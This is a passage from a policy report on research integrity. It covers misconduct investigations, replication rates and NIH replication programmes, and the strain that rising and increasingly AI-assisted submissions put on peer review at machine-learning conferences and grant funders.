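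Outside detection also takes up universities' time. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law firm's alert, attributes a two-decade rise in allegations partly to anonymous posts by critics on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Universities must assess these complaints even when they turn out to describe honest mistakes.

### How likely is a finding?

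Researchers have tried to measure misconduct by asking scientists about themselves, asking them about colleagues and searching papers for altered images.

Daniele Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in the Netherlands with a method that hid each person's answer from the surveyors. They estimated that 4.3 per cent had fabricated data in the previous three years.

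Titus, Wells and Rhoades (2008), in *Repairing Research Integrity*, asked NIH-funded scientists about suspected misconduct they had seen in their own departments. They estimated about 2,325 suspected incidents a year among 155,000 researchers, assuming that those who did not reply had seen none. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined images in 20,621 biomedical papers and found problems in 3.8 per cent of the papers. At least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

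The table compares these estimates with the ten findings ORI usually makes each year and the two it made in 2025. The calculations apply both surveys of scientists' own conduct to 155,000 researchers, with one incident counted for each person who admitted misconduct and an assumed average of 15 years' work for Fanelli's respondents. The image estimate uses an assumed total of 30,000 relevant NIH-funded papers a year.

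| Basis of estimate | Incidents or papers a year | Odds with ten findings | Odds with two findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, admissions over a career | 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues, admissions over three years | 2,200 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Titus and colleagues, incidents seen by others | 2,325 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Bik and colleagues, suspicious images | 570 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 290 |

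The estimates differ more than tenfold, but even under the most favourable one, a scientist who fabricates data once has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a federal finding in an ordinary year.

None of these odds is exact, because the surveys and the findings count different things. A survey counts people who admit something or suspect a colleague. People who fabricate data may also lie in a survey, and several people may report the same incident. The image study counts papers, some of which may contain honest mistakes. An ORI finding names one person, may cover ten papers, and requires proof of both the act and the state of mind. It also concerns only federally supported health research, usually from several years earlier, whereas Fanelli's and Gopalakrishna's respondents included scientists in many other fields.

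ORI's findings also understate how often scientists get caught. Universities found misconduct in an average of about 66 of the cases that ORI closed each year in 2024 and 2025. That is about one for every 35 cases of misconduct estimated by Titus and colleagues. If each fabrication carried the same independent risk, a scientist who fabricated data ten times would have about a one in four chance of a university finding. To deter someone who cheats once, the penalty would need to be at least 35 times as large as the gain. Losing a career may be that severe, so the system may still deter some scientists despite the low odds.

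### Should universities investigate their own staff?

The system's main weakness is that a university can lose by finding misconduct. It may have to repay grants and explain itself to the press, and it may lose the overhead payments that a successful scientist brings in. Part 93 requires investigators to have no unresolved conflicts of interest with the accused, the accuser or the witnesses, but it allows a university to investigate even when its own money or reputation is at stake. At Dana-Farber, the institute's president had co-written disputed papers, and employees would have found it awkward to judge her.

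ORI also sees less of the cases that universities drop. A university must send ORI its inquiry report if it decides to investigate, but otherwise it must only keep its records in case ORI asks for them. ORI therefore can't easily tell whether a university that reports no misconduct has honest scientists or has avoided looking. ORI can take over a case, put the university under special review or withdraw its assurance. Withdrawing a large university's assurance would stop NIH money for hundreds of innocent researchers, so the university may reasonably doubt that ORI would ever do it. ORI handled 18 compliance reviews in 2025.

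There is still a good case for letting universities investigate first. They can secure a laboratory's computers the day an allegation arrives, order staff to cooperate and find people who understand the experiments. Federal investigators had years and the help of the Secret Service in the Imanishi-Kari case, and still failed to prove misconduct. Universities found misconduct in 61 per cent of the investigated cases that ORI closed in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025, though these percentages leave out allegations that universities dismissed before the investigation stage.

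Other countries have taken the decision away from universities. In Sweden, a national board has judged allegations of serious misconduct since 2020. The change followed the case of Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon who implanted artificial windpipes. The Karolinska Institute cleared him in 2015 but found him responsible for misconduct in 2018. An independent board has no prominent professor of its own to protect, but it still depends on the university for evidence.

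Having an independent body investigate misconduct would cost little relative to NIH's budget. Michalek and colleagues (2010) estimated that one investigation at an American cancer centre cost $525,000. At that price, investigating all 147 cases that ORI opened in 2025 would cost about $77 million, or roughly a sixth of one per cent of NIH's budget. Universities already pay much of this, so an independent body would mostly change who pays. An office with two dozen staff would find it harder to recruit enough qualified investigators than to cover the cost.

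The government could split the work between the university, which would secure the records and report the allegation at once, and an outside panel, which would judge the evidence. Part 93 already allows universities to use a consortium, so they could try this without a new law. ORI could also re-examine a random sample of the inquiries that universities closed without investigating, using records the universities must already keep. If outside reviewers would have pursued many of those cases, Congress would have a much stronger reason to create an independent investigator.

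## Checking results through replication

A funder could stop every scientist from inventing data and still pay for many wrong findings. Peer reviewers judge a project before its results exist, and auditors check where the money went. Learning whether a finding is true usually requires replication, which means testing it again with new data. Replication is the closest a funder comes to directly checking the quality of the research it paid for.

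Reproducing a result is a narrower check, which means rerunning the original analysis with the original data and code. This can expose a spreadsheet error, but if the data came from a contaminated cell line, the result will be wrong every time. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) defines the terms differently. There, replicability means getting the same result with the same methods, while reproducibility means that independent researchers confirm a hypothesis by several methods. Under these definitions, NIH could run a large reproducibility programme without repeating any published experiment.

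### What a second experiment adds

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 per cent of true effects (a statistical power of 80 per cent) and wrongly report an effect in 5 per cent of the cases where none exists. The scientists get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of their positive results are true. John Ioannidis used similar calculations in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false.

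A second laboratory now repeats all 125 positive experiments with 90 per cent power. It confirms 72 of the 80 true findings and about two of the 45 false ones, so 97 per cent of the findings that pass both tests are true.

Selective reporting makes the original result much less trustworthy. If each scientist measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one worked, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to 23 per cent. The second column below assumes that the scientist always finds the real effect when there is one, and that the second laboratory tests only the outcome reported in the paper.

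| | One planned outcome | Best of five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 100 |
| False positives | 45 | 204 |
| Chance that a positive result is true | 64% | 33% |
| Share of positive results that replicate | 59% | 33% |
| Chance that a finding is true after a successful replication | 97% | 90% |
| Chance that it is true after a failed one | 16% | 5% |

Unpublished studies can mislead readers. If twenty laboratories test the same false hypothesis, there is about a two in three chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, everyone else sees its positive result and none of the negative ones.

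The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories make independent mistakes. If both buy the same faulty antibody, a second success adds little.

### How often published findings replicate

In 2012 the drug company Amgen reported that it had tried to confirm the results of 53 prominent papers as a basis for possible work on cancer and blood diseases. It succeeded with only six, even though its scientists sometimes worked beside the original researchers (*How Research Funders Can Support Replication*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Amgen did not name the papers, so outsiders could not check its conclusions.

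Later projects published their methods. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, organised hundreds of volunteers to repeat 100 psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. It then helped run a project on cancer biology, which finished in 2021. A network of laboratories in Brazil repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers and released its results in 2025. DARPA paid for the latest large project as part of its SCORE programme, which also looked for quicker ways to judge whether claims in the social sciences are reliable. The project's main result was that 49 per cent of 164 papers held up, according to Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026).

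| Project | What researchers repeated | Main criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies from three leading journals | Statistically significant result in the original direction | 36% of the 97 originally positive results |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers | Effect passed more of five tests than it failed | 46% of 112 effects |
| Brazil, 2025 | 47 experiments using three common laboratory methods | Experiment passed at least half of the tests that applied | 21% |
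| SCORE, 2026 | Claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | Statistically significant result in the original direction | 49% of papers |

The fields can't be reliably ranked by these rates because the projects used different criteria and chose their studies differently. The cancer project picked influential papers, for example, while the Brazilian team drew its experiments from a random sample of articles.

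Effects also tended to be smaller when researchers measured them again. In psychology the average effect was about half its original size, and in cancer biology the median effect was 85 per cent smaller. Some shrinkage is normal even among true findings, because an experiment that overestimates an effect is more likely to reach statistical significance and get published.

Psychology's replication rate of 36 per cent is much closer to the 33 per cent in the selective-reporting column than to the 59 per cent in the other column. This could mean that psychologists reported their results selectively, but it would also fit a field where fewer than one hypothesis in ten was true.

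The cancer project showed that even repeating an experiment can be hard. Its organisers planned 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them without help, and about a third of the original authors gave no help or did not reply. The completed experiments may therefore have come disproportionately from more cooperative laboratories. This difficulty would itself be useful for a funder to know about, since it had paid for work that other scientists could not repeat.

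### Why a failed replication is hard to interpret

A true finding will fail to replicate one time in ten when the replication has 90 per cent power. In the first column of the table above, a finding that fails to replicate still has a 16 per cent chance of being true.

The chance that a replication will fail is often higher than planned, because replicators commonly choose their sample size by assuming that the original estimate of the effect was accurate. If the true effect is only half as large, a study planned for 90 per cent power has about 37 per cent, so it will usually fail even though the effect exists. Estimating the size of the effect, with its margin of error, is more useful than declaring success or failure.

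Small differences in procedure can also affect results. Two cancer laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, spent more than a year trying to understand why they got different results from similar breast tissue. They found the reason when their scientists worked side by side. Neither group had made a mistake, but one stirred the tissue vigorously to separate the cells, and the other rocked it gently for longer.

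Critics of the 2015 psychology replication project thought differences between the original studies and the replications explained many of the failures to replicate. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues pointed to a study in which Stanford students watched a video about admissions at their own university, while the replicators showed the same video to students in Amsterdam.

A later project, Many Labs 5, tested this objection on ten of the disputed studies. Its researchers revised the procedures after peer review and ran them in several laboratories with much larger samples. The revised versions produced effects about as small as those in the earlier replications, and far smaller than those in the original studies. Ten studies are too few to settle the question for a whole field, but poor copying does not seem to explain most of these failures.

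### What funders have tried

Researchers have little reason to repeat someone else's work, because journals and universities give more credit for new findings. Funders have tried to make the original studies more reliable, and a few have paid for replication directly.

| Response | What it can catch or prevent | How a researcher can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour criteria in grant review | Weak designs and unverified materials | Promise careful methods and not use them |
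| Data-sharing mandate | Errors in the analysis | Share incomplete or badly labelled data |
| Preregistration | Changing the main outcome after seeing the data | Depart from the plan and hope nobody compares |
| Registered report | The same, and the suppression of disappointing results | Run the study first and submit it as a plan |
| Payment for replication | Findings that do not recur | Withhold materials or advice |

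Collins and Tabak, then the two most senior officials at NIH, wrote in 2014 that they shared the growing concern about reproducibility. Some NIH institutes had already asked reviewers to assess rigour, and the whole agency soon did the same. Applicants must address the weaknesses of the research they build on, the design of their experiments, biological variables such as sex, and the identity of key materials such as cell lines. NIH also encourages grantees to describe in their yearly reports how they kept results unbiased.

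These criteria improve what scientists promise to do. They may also improve the research itself, but NIH has little evidence on whether they do. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists the outcomes of the agency's earlier efforts, but most are outputs such as revised application instructions, reporting checklists and training modules.

Data sharing works better when researchers must deposit their data than when they only offer to send it. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 papers that had promised it on request, and received it for only about 7 per cent. Under NIH's 2023 policy, researchers submit a plan for sharing data, so the policy's effect depends on whether program officers check that researchers follow the plan.

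Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the main outcome and the analysis before seeing the data. NIH requires this of clinical trials, though not of most laboratory research. A public plan lets readers detect when a scientist has switched outcomes, but only if they compare it with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their plans and found that 58 had discrepancies needing correction.

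In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before the scientist collects data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that she follows the plan. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because scientists may choose this format for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that 96 per cent of a field's predictions come true.

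In 2016, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for replication. Its €3 million pilot covered both reanalysis of existing data and studies that collected new data. The council asked for proposals to repeat influential work, so researchers competed to check findings that mattered to others and could put a grant on their record for doing so. But a scheme like this covers only the studies that researchers want to repeat, so it cannot show how reliable the funder's portfolio is as a whole.

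### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had registered their main outcome in advance.

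Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to call that the main outcome, roughly half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. This is the best reason to think that registration made a difference.

But the study has no comparison group, because registration began for all these trials at about the same time. Medical care also changed, and once most heart patients take statins and aspirin, a new drug has fewer heart attacks left to prevent. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Both would reduce the success rate even if every investigator before 2000 had reported honestly. With so few trials, all from one institute, the study cannot show how much registration contributed to the drop. It does suggest that a funder should not assume that fewer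 positive results mean its research has become worse.

### NIH pays for a few replications

In 2024, after Congress told it to fund replication, NIH began offering grantees up to $50,000 to have a study repeated by a contract research organisation, a company that runs experiments for a fee. Good Science Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for better research funding, welcomed the money in *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* but criticised the terms. Applicants had to provide methods and unique materials promptly, so in practice they could nominate only their own work. NIH also said it would not publish the results without the investigator's consent.

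The offer appealed least to the scientists whose work NIH most needed to check. A researcher who doubts her own finding has good reason not to volunteer, and one whose finding fails to replicate can keep that result private. Kaiser (2025) reported in *NIH sets out to double check biomedical studies* that even on these terms, few investigators were interested at first. By May 2026 the contract company had completed eight projects.

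Keeping a replication's result confidential can still save money, because a scientist who learns that her finding does not hold up may drop the project. But other laboratories may go on building on her published paper. NIH could have required applicants to agree in advance to publication of the replication's result, though even fewer would then have applied.

NIH then launched a replication prize in September 2025. NIH (2026) announced 20 winners of up to $5,000 each for proposing what to replicate, and 15 winners of up to $50,000 each for having made replication part of their normal work. A policy analyst at RAND won for proposing to re-examine a trial of elective labour induction, to see whether wider use would harm other births by straining hospitals. The prizes, worth at most $850,000 in total, produced a list of candidates for replication, but $5,000 is too little to pay for most of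 the studies.

In February 2026 NIH opened a central website on replication, and it describes a wider initiative to treat replication studies as a foundation of good science. It has since invited applications on improving rigour through a "highlighted topic". NIH uses these topics to tell scientists what interests it, but does not offer separate funding for them.

### R3PEATS loses its replication centres

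NIH's largest proposal is R3PEATS, a five-year programme whose design has changed twice. NIH's January 2026 outline, *R3PEATS*, budgeted $175 million. Of this, $100 million would fund centres that repeat influential biomedical studies in several laboratories and publish the results. Most of the rest would pay for research on incentives and for training.

NIH took the plan to its Council of Councils, a group of 27 advisers drawn largely from the advisory councils of NIH's institutes. Members liked the aim but asked for more detail and more participating laboratories. In May NIH returned with a revised plan, *R3PEATS* (2026), which cut the total to $161.7 million and the centres' share to $74.4 million. Scientists outside the programme would suggest studies, and a committee of outside experts would choose among them with NIH. For each experiment, the centres would set the threshold for success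 in advance and report the size and uncertainty of the effect. These rules would have dealt with several of the problems of interpretation described above.

Council members still feared that a few institutions would control replication and that NIH would end up deciding which findings were strong, according to FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026). Neely (2026) reported in *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* that the council voted to defer the proposal.

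A third version was due for a vote on 10 September. Later that month NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced a programme of $174 million. Reason reports that the money now goes to:

- networks and community work ($44.75 million);
- small projects on rigour ($42.4 million);
- "multi-team triangulation" ($45 million);
- awards for groups of researchers who promote rigour ($38.25 million);
- NIH staff and workshops ($3.75 million).

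None of it is reserved for replicating published findings. The earlier versions scheduled spending to start in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

Aaron Brown, who wrote the Reason article, concludes that NIH asked its grantees whether it should check their work and they said no. This is close to what Braun meant by an agency captured by the scientists it pays. Many council members hold NIH grants, so they do have an interest in the answer. Yet their worry about an official arbiter is reasonable. Bhattacharya expresses a similar one in *Launching a Second Scientific Revolution* (2026), where he objects that a few people, including the directors of agencies like his own, have the power to say what is true in science. NIH could have addressed this worry by letting independent centres publish their estimates without an official verdict.

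Triangulation, in which several teams approach one question by different methods, may still be valuable because it protects against a flaw that two identical experiments would share. But when a different method gives a different answer, the funder cannot easily tell whether the original experiment was wrong. Repeating the experiment is a more direct way to find out which published results a drug company or another grantee can safely build on.

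Replication is affordable. Earlier replications cost about $50,000 per paper, according to Reason, so the $100 million in the January plan could have paid for 2,000, though repeating each study in several laboratories would have reduced the number. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in 2025 that at least 20 per cent of NIH's budget should go to replication. That would be about $9.4 billion a year, enough for 188,000 replications, many more than NIH could plausibly use.

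### The Gold Standard Science order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lists nine principles for research that agencies conduct or fund. For example, research should be reproducible and free of conflicts of interest, and scientists should be open about error and uncertainty and willing to accept negative results.

Supporters argue that unreliable research wastes public money and misleads patients. Bhattacharya cites eggs, which Americans heard were dangerous when he was young and now hear are healthy. Scientists pressing for reform had promoted most of the nine principles for years. In *NIH and NSF respond to order for "gold standard science"*, Hujber judged that the agencies' plans looked less disruptive than many researchers had feared. For instance, NIH and NSF promised to help scientists share negative results.

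Each agency head must choose a senior appointee to handle alleged violations of the principles, and the appointee's office can correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. The main objection, raised in an open letter signed by thousands of scientists, is that political appointees could use these powers to suppress findings they disliked.

An appointee could do this without lying. If she ordered five replications of a true finding, each with 90 per cent power, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one failed, and she could cite that failure. She could also demand replication only of unwelcome findings, or demand it of research that nobody can repeat, such as a study that followed people through decades of air pollution.

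Independent analysts can check a study that relies on confidential data without making the data public. In 1993 Harvard researchers linked fine-particle air pollution in six American cities to earlier deaths. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The Health Effects Institute, which the government and the car industry fund jointly, arranged for independent analysts to examine the records privately, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the findings. In January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that favoured studies with publicly available data, which would have counted against studies like the Harvard one. A court struck the rule down within weeks.

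The order would be harder to abuse if agencies set rules in advance for choosing studies and judging results, and gave both tasks to people the appointees could not fire.

### Choosing what to repeat

A funder that cannot replicate every finding could choose those on which the most money or patients depend. Suppose NIH is about to spend $10 million on a clinical trial based on a laboratory finding with a 64 per cent chance of being true. The trial is worthless if the finding is false. A $50,000 replication with 90 per cent power would fail about 41 per cent of the time, and cancelling the trial after a failure would save $4 million on average.

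The funder would also cancel some trials that would have worked. After a failed replication, the finding still has a 16 per cent chance of being true, so the trial is still worth running if a true finding would bring benefits of more than about $63 million. For a possible treatment for a common cancer, it may be sensible to run another replication after one failure.

The funder needs to know how doubtful a finding is as well as how important it is, because a second test adds little when twenty laboratories have already relied on a result successfully. Small samples and results barely past the threshold for significance are warning signs. Scientists' opinions also help. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on the outcomes of psychology replications, and the market prices predicted 71 per cent of 41 outcomes correctly. This was useful for deciding which studies to replicate,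 but it would be unfair to condemn a study on those odds.

Peder Isager and colleagues have proposed weighing a finding's value and uncertainty against the cost of repeating it. Under this approach, a cheap test of a moderately important claim can take priority over an expensive test of a famous one. But somebody has to estimate the value and uncertainty, and specialists on a committee may find reasons not to test their friends' work.

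Random selection removes that choice, and it is the only one of these methods that can show how reliable a funder's research is overall. To estimate the replication rate to within 5 percentage points, a funder would need to replicate about 400 studies, which would cost $20 million at $50,000 each. Replicating about 100 studies, for $5 million, would give an estimate to within 10 points. Clinical trials and long studies of people would need cheaper checks, such as an independent reanalysis of the data.

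A yearly random draw might also deter careless work. If NIH drew 400 papers a year from the 30,000 assumed earlier, a laboratory that published five papers a year would have about an even chance of facing at least one replication within a decade. Since a true finding can fail to replicate by chance, NIH should not punish anyone for a single failure. It could instead ask the laboratory to share its records and help with a second attempt, and count a refusal against the laboratory's next application.

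## Rationing peer review as submissions multiply

Peer review depends on specialists' time, which most of them give without pay. The effects of submissions outgrowing the supply of reviewers are clearest in machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at annual conferences that review papers much as journals do and release their numbers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

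| Venue or funding scheme | Earlier count | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main programme | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | about 200% |
| arXiv, September only | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 96% |
| ERC Starting Grants | about 4,800 (2026 call) | 7,710 (2027 call) | 60% |
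| ERC Advanced Grants | 2,534 (2024) | 3,458 (2026) | 36% |

ICML and ICLR are the other two leading machine-learning conferences, and arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Two of the conference figures are unofficial. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) cites a study of 24,661 ICML submissions. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critic's blog post, puts the total above 33,000, perhaps because it counts papers that authors never completed. The ICLR 2027 figure comes from a social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), which repeats a claim that this round drew more submissions than all earlier rounds combined.

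### More researchers, or more papers each?

AI writing cannot explain most of the growth in submissions to NeurIPS. Submissions rose by about 41 per cent a year between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, according to yearly counts from Paper Copilot, an unofficial statistics site. The field was attracting more people throughout.

The latest jump at arXiv is harder to explain this way. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016 and 20,569 for September 2024, a rise of just under 10 per cent a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more than that. Most of the increase came within a year, as *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (RMF24) gives 26,646 submissions for September 2025.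 Boboris also reports that submissions per author are rising sharply, which an influx of new researchers would not cause by itself.

The 15,600 extra papers are only a rough guide to the effect of AI, because September was an unusually heavy month. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 30 per cent over the first nine months of 2026. Some of the extra papers may also describe good research that scientists could now write up faster.

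Grant figures are even harder to interpret. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* reports that the surge came just after the European Research Council made more early-career and mid-career researchers eligible. But applications for Starting Grants had already risen by 22 and 13 per cent in the two previous calls. Applications for Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers and were not part of the change, also rose by 36 per cent in two years. The ERC expects to fund about one in 20 of the latest Starting Grant applicants.

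### The reviewers' hours

Suppose that each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 needed four reviews, and that each review took four hours. The reviewers would have spent 345,200 hours, or about 173 person-years of 2,000 hours each. That is about 17 hours for each of the 20,518 reviewers, not counting the time of the 1,862 senior people who supervised them.

Figures from ICLR (2026) support the first assumption. The 2026 conference collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews for each paper that entered review. The estimate of four hours per review is less certain, and if reviewers spent only two, the total would halve.

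At the same workload, 60,000 submissions would take 960,000 hours, or 480 person-years. ICLR would need about 57,000 reviewers, three times as many as it had in 2026. NeurIPS warns that recruiting more reviewers brings in less experienced ones. It also found evidence of fake reviewer accounts and of authors colluding with reviewers, so it relied less on reviewers' choice of papers and more on matching software. This change probably sent some papers to the wrong reviewers.

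Under these assumptions, every submission takes 16 hours of other people's time. An author who spends months on a paper puts in far more time than that, but if an AI system lets her produce one in an afternoon, reviewers do most of the work and she has little reason to hold back a doubtful paper.

arXiv's volunteer moderators do not review the science in depth, but even a brief check takes a lot of work at this scale. Xataka puts their number between 150 and 300, so each would have had 135 to 270 papers to check in September 2026. The submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

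### When a polished paper costs nothing

Reviewers have long treated careful writing as a sign of careful research. This works only while careful writing takes longer for people with weak results. Suppose an author will spend up to 100 hours writing a paper to get it accepted. A scientist with sound results needs 50 hours to write a convincing paper, while one with weak results needs 150, because she has to disguise the gaps. Only the first will write one. If an AI system cuts both times by four-fifths, to 10 and 30 hours, both will write convincing papers and reviewers will have to find the gaps themselves.

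Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this change in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, a study of about two million preprints. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers that showed little sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Researchers who appeared to have adopted AI also posted about a third more papers on arXiv. The gains were largest among those who were probably not native English speakers, so relying on the old signal had penalised some good scientists for their English.

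Making applications quicker to write also attracts weaker applicants. In the earlier example based on Adda and Ottaviani's model, a grant application took 100 hours, and researchers applied only if they had at least a 20 per cent chance of winning. If AI cuts the work to 25 hours, a 5 per cent chance is enough. A funder that awarded ten grants at random would then receive 200 applications instead of 50. Applicants would still spend 5,000 hours in total, but reviewers would have four times as much to read.

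More weak submissions lower the average quality of accepted papers even if reviewers judge each paper as well as before. If reviewers accept 60 per cent of good papers and 15 per cent of weak ones, and receive 1,000 of each, 80 per cent of the papers they accept are good. Tripling the number of weak papers lowers that share to 57 per cent.

### Invented citations, paper mills and machine-written papers

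Some of the careless papers that reviewers accept are easy to identify afterwards. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, or about 1 per cent. Each paper had at least three reviewers. One paper credited a source to "John Doe and Jane Smith". The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero was also promoting a new citation checker, but anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists.

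ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for invented references before acceptance. Its software compared references with bibliographic databases and the web, but it often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before any rejection. An invented reference shows that nobody read the source, but an author can correct her references and still have invented her data.

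Paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them, existed before ChatGPT. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 9,600 papers in 2023, most of them published before ChatGPT's release. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every year and a half, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers.

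About 8,200 of the Hindawi papers had co-authors from China. The Decoder describes a study of elite Chinese universities by Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang (2024), which traces misconduct partly to a chain of delegation in which each principal asked for something it could count. The central government asked for "world-class" universities, administrators turned this into ranking targets, and faculties tightened the targets further because they feared missing them. Junior scientists told the researchers that they had no choice but to fabricate data or hire ghostwriters.

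AI can also turn public data into papers of doubtful value without inventing anything. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 formulaic papers that used NHANES, a large American health survey, to link one factor to one disease. Researchers published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Anyone who tests enough pairs of factors and diseases will find some links that look significant by chance.

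AI research systems have had a few papers accepted with little human help. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, but the company withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted well over half of its submissions, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Later that year the start-up Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a more selective venue. People checked that paper's results and prepared its figures. Because companies choose which successes to announce, these cases don't show how often such papers pass review.

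### How noisy review was before the surge

In 2014 the NeurIPS conference tested how consistent its peer review was by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. They disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Committees that picked the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other.

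NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and a second round of review would have changed about half of the accepted papers. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but that growth alone had not made review clearly worse. However, the organisers' analysis suggested that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the selection more arbitrary. If ICLR received 60,000 submissions in 2027 and accepted the same number of papers as in 2026, its acceptance rate would be about 9 per cent.

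Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no relation among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers. Like the grant panels discussed earlier, the reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

Noise in reviews also encourages authors to resubmit rejected papers. A paper with a 25 per cent chance at each conference has a 58 per cent chance of acceptance within three attempts, and may use 48 reviewer hours in the process. AI reduces the work of resubmitting by rewriting the paper for the next deadline.

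### Caps, fees and other limits

| Limit | A rule in use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per author | ICLR 2027: 20 papers each, and only one without an author qualified to review | Authors add a qualified colleague who did no work |
| Cap per submitter | arXiv: two papers a month and three active submissions | Co-authors take turns |
| Cap per investigator | NIH: six applications a year | A colleague leads the seventh |
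| Fee | IJCAI 2026, another AI conference: $100 if any author has another submission | Rich laboratories pay |
| Compulsory reviewing | ICML: each paper supplies a reviewer, with exemptions | Unwilling reviewers do poor work |
| Early rejection | AAAI 2026, also an AI conference: weaker papers leave after a first phase | Authors send them elsewhere |
| Self-ranking | ICML: authors rank their own papers | Authors with one paper have nothing to rank |

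A high cap on submissions per author affects hardly anyone. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* reports that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before. ICLR's stricter limit applies to papers with no author qualified to review, which made up about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026. About 40 per cent of these had authors who submitted several such papers. Reviewers accepted papers from this group at about half the rate of the others, but ICLR says that many were excellent. Submissions roughly tripled despite both limits, though they might have risen further without them.

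Boboris calls arXiv's limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time submitters already needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, under a rule dating from January. A paper with clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, can bring a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

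NIH's cap of six applications per investigator per year took effect in September 2025, after the agency found that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written. Few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the cap mainly stops extreme cases. A tighter cap would do more, because a researcher who may submit only two papers or proposals has to choose her best, and she knows things about their quality that reviewers do not. But a large laboratory with five good ideas would have to hold three back.

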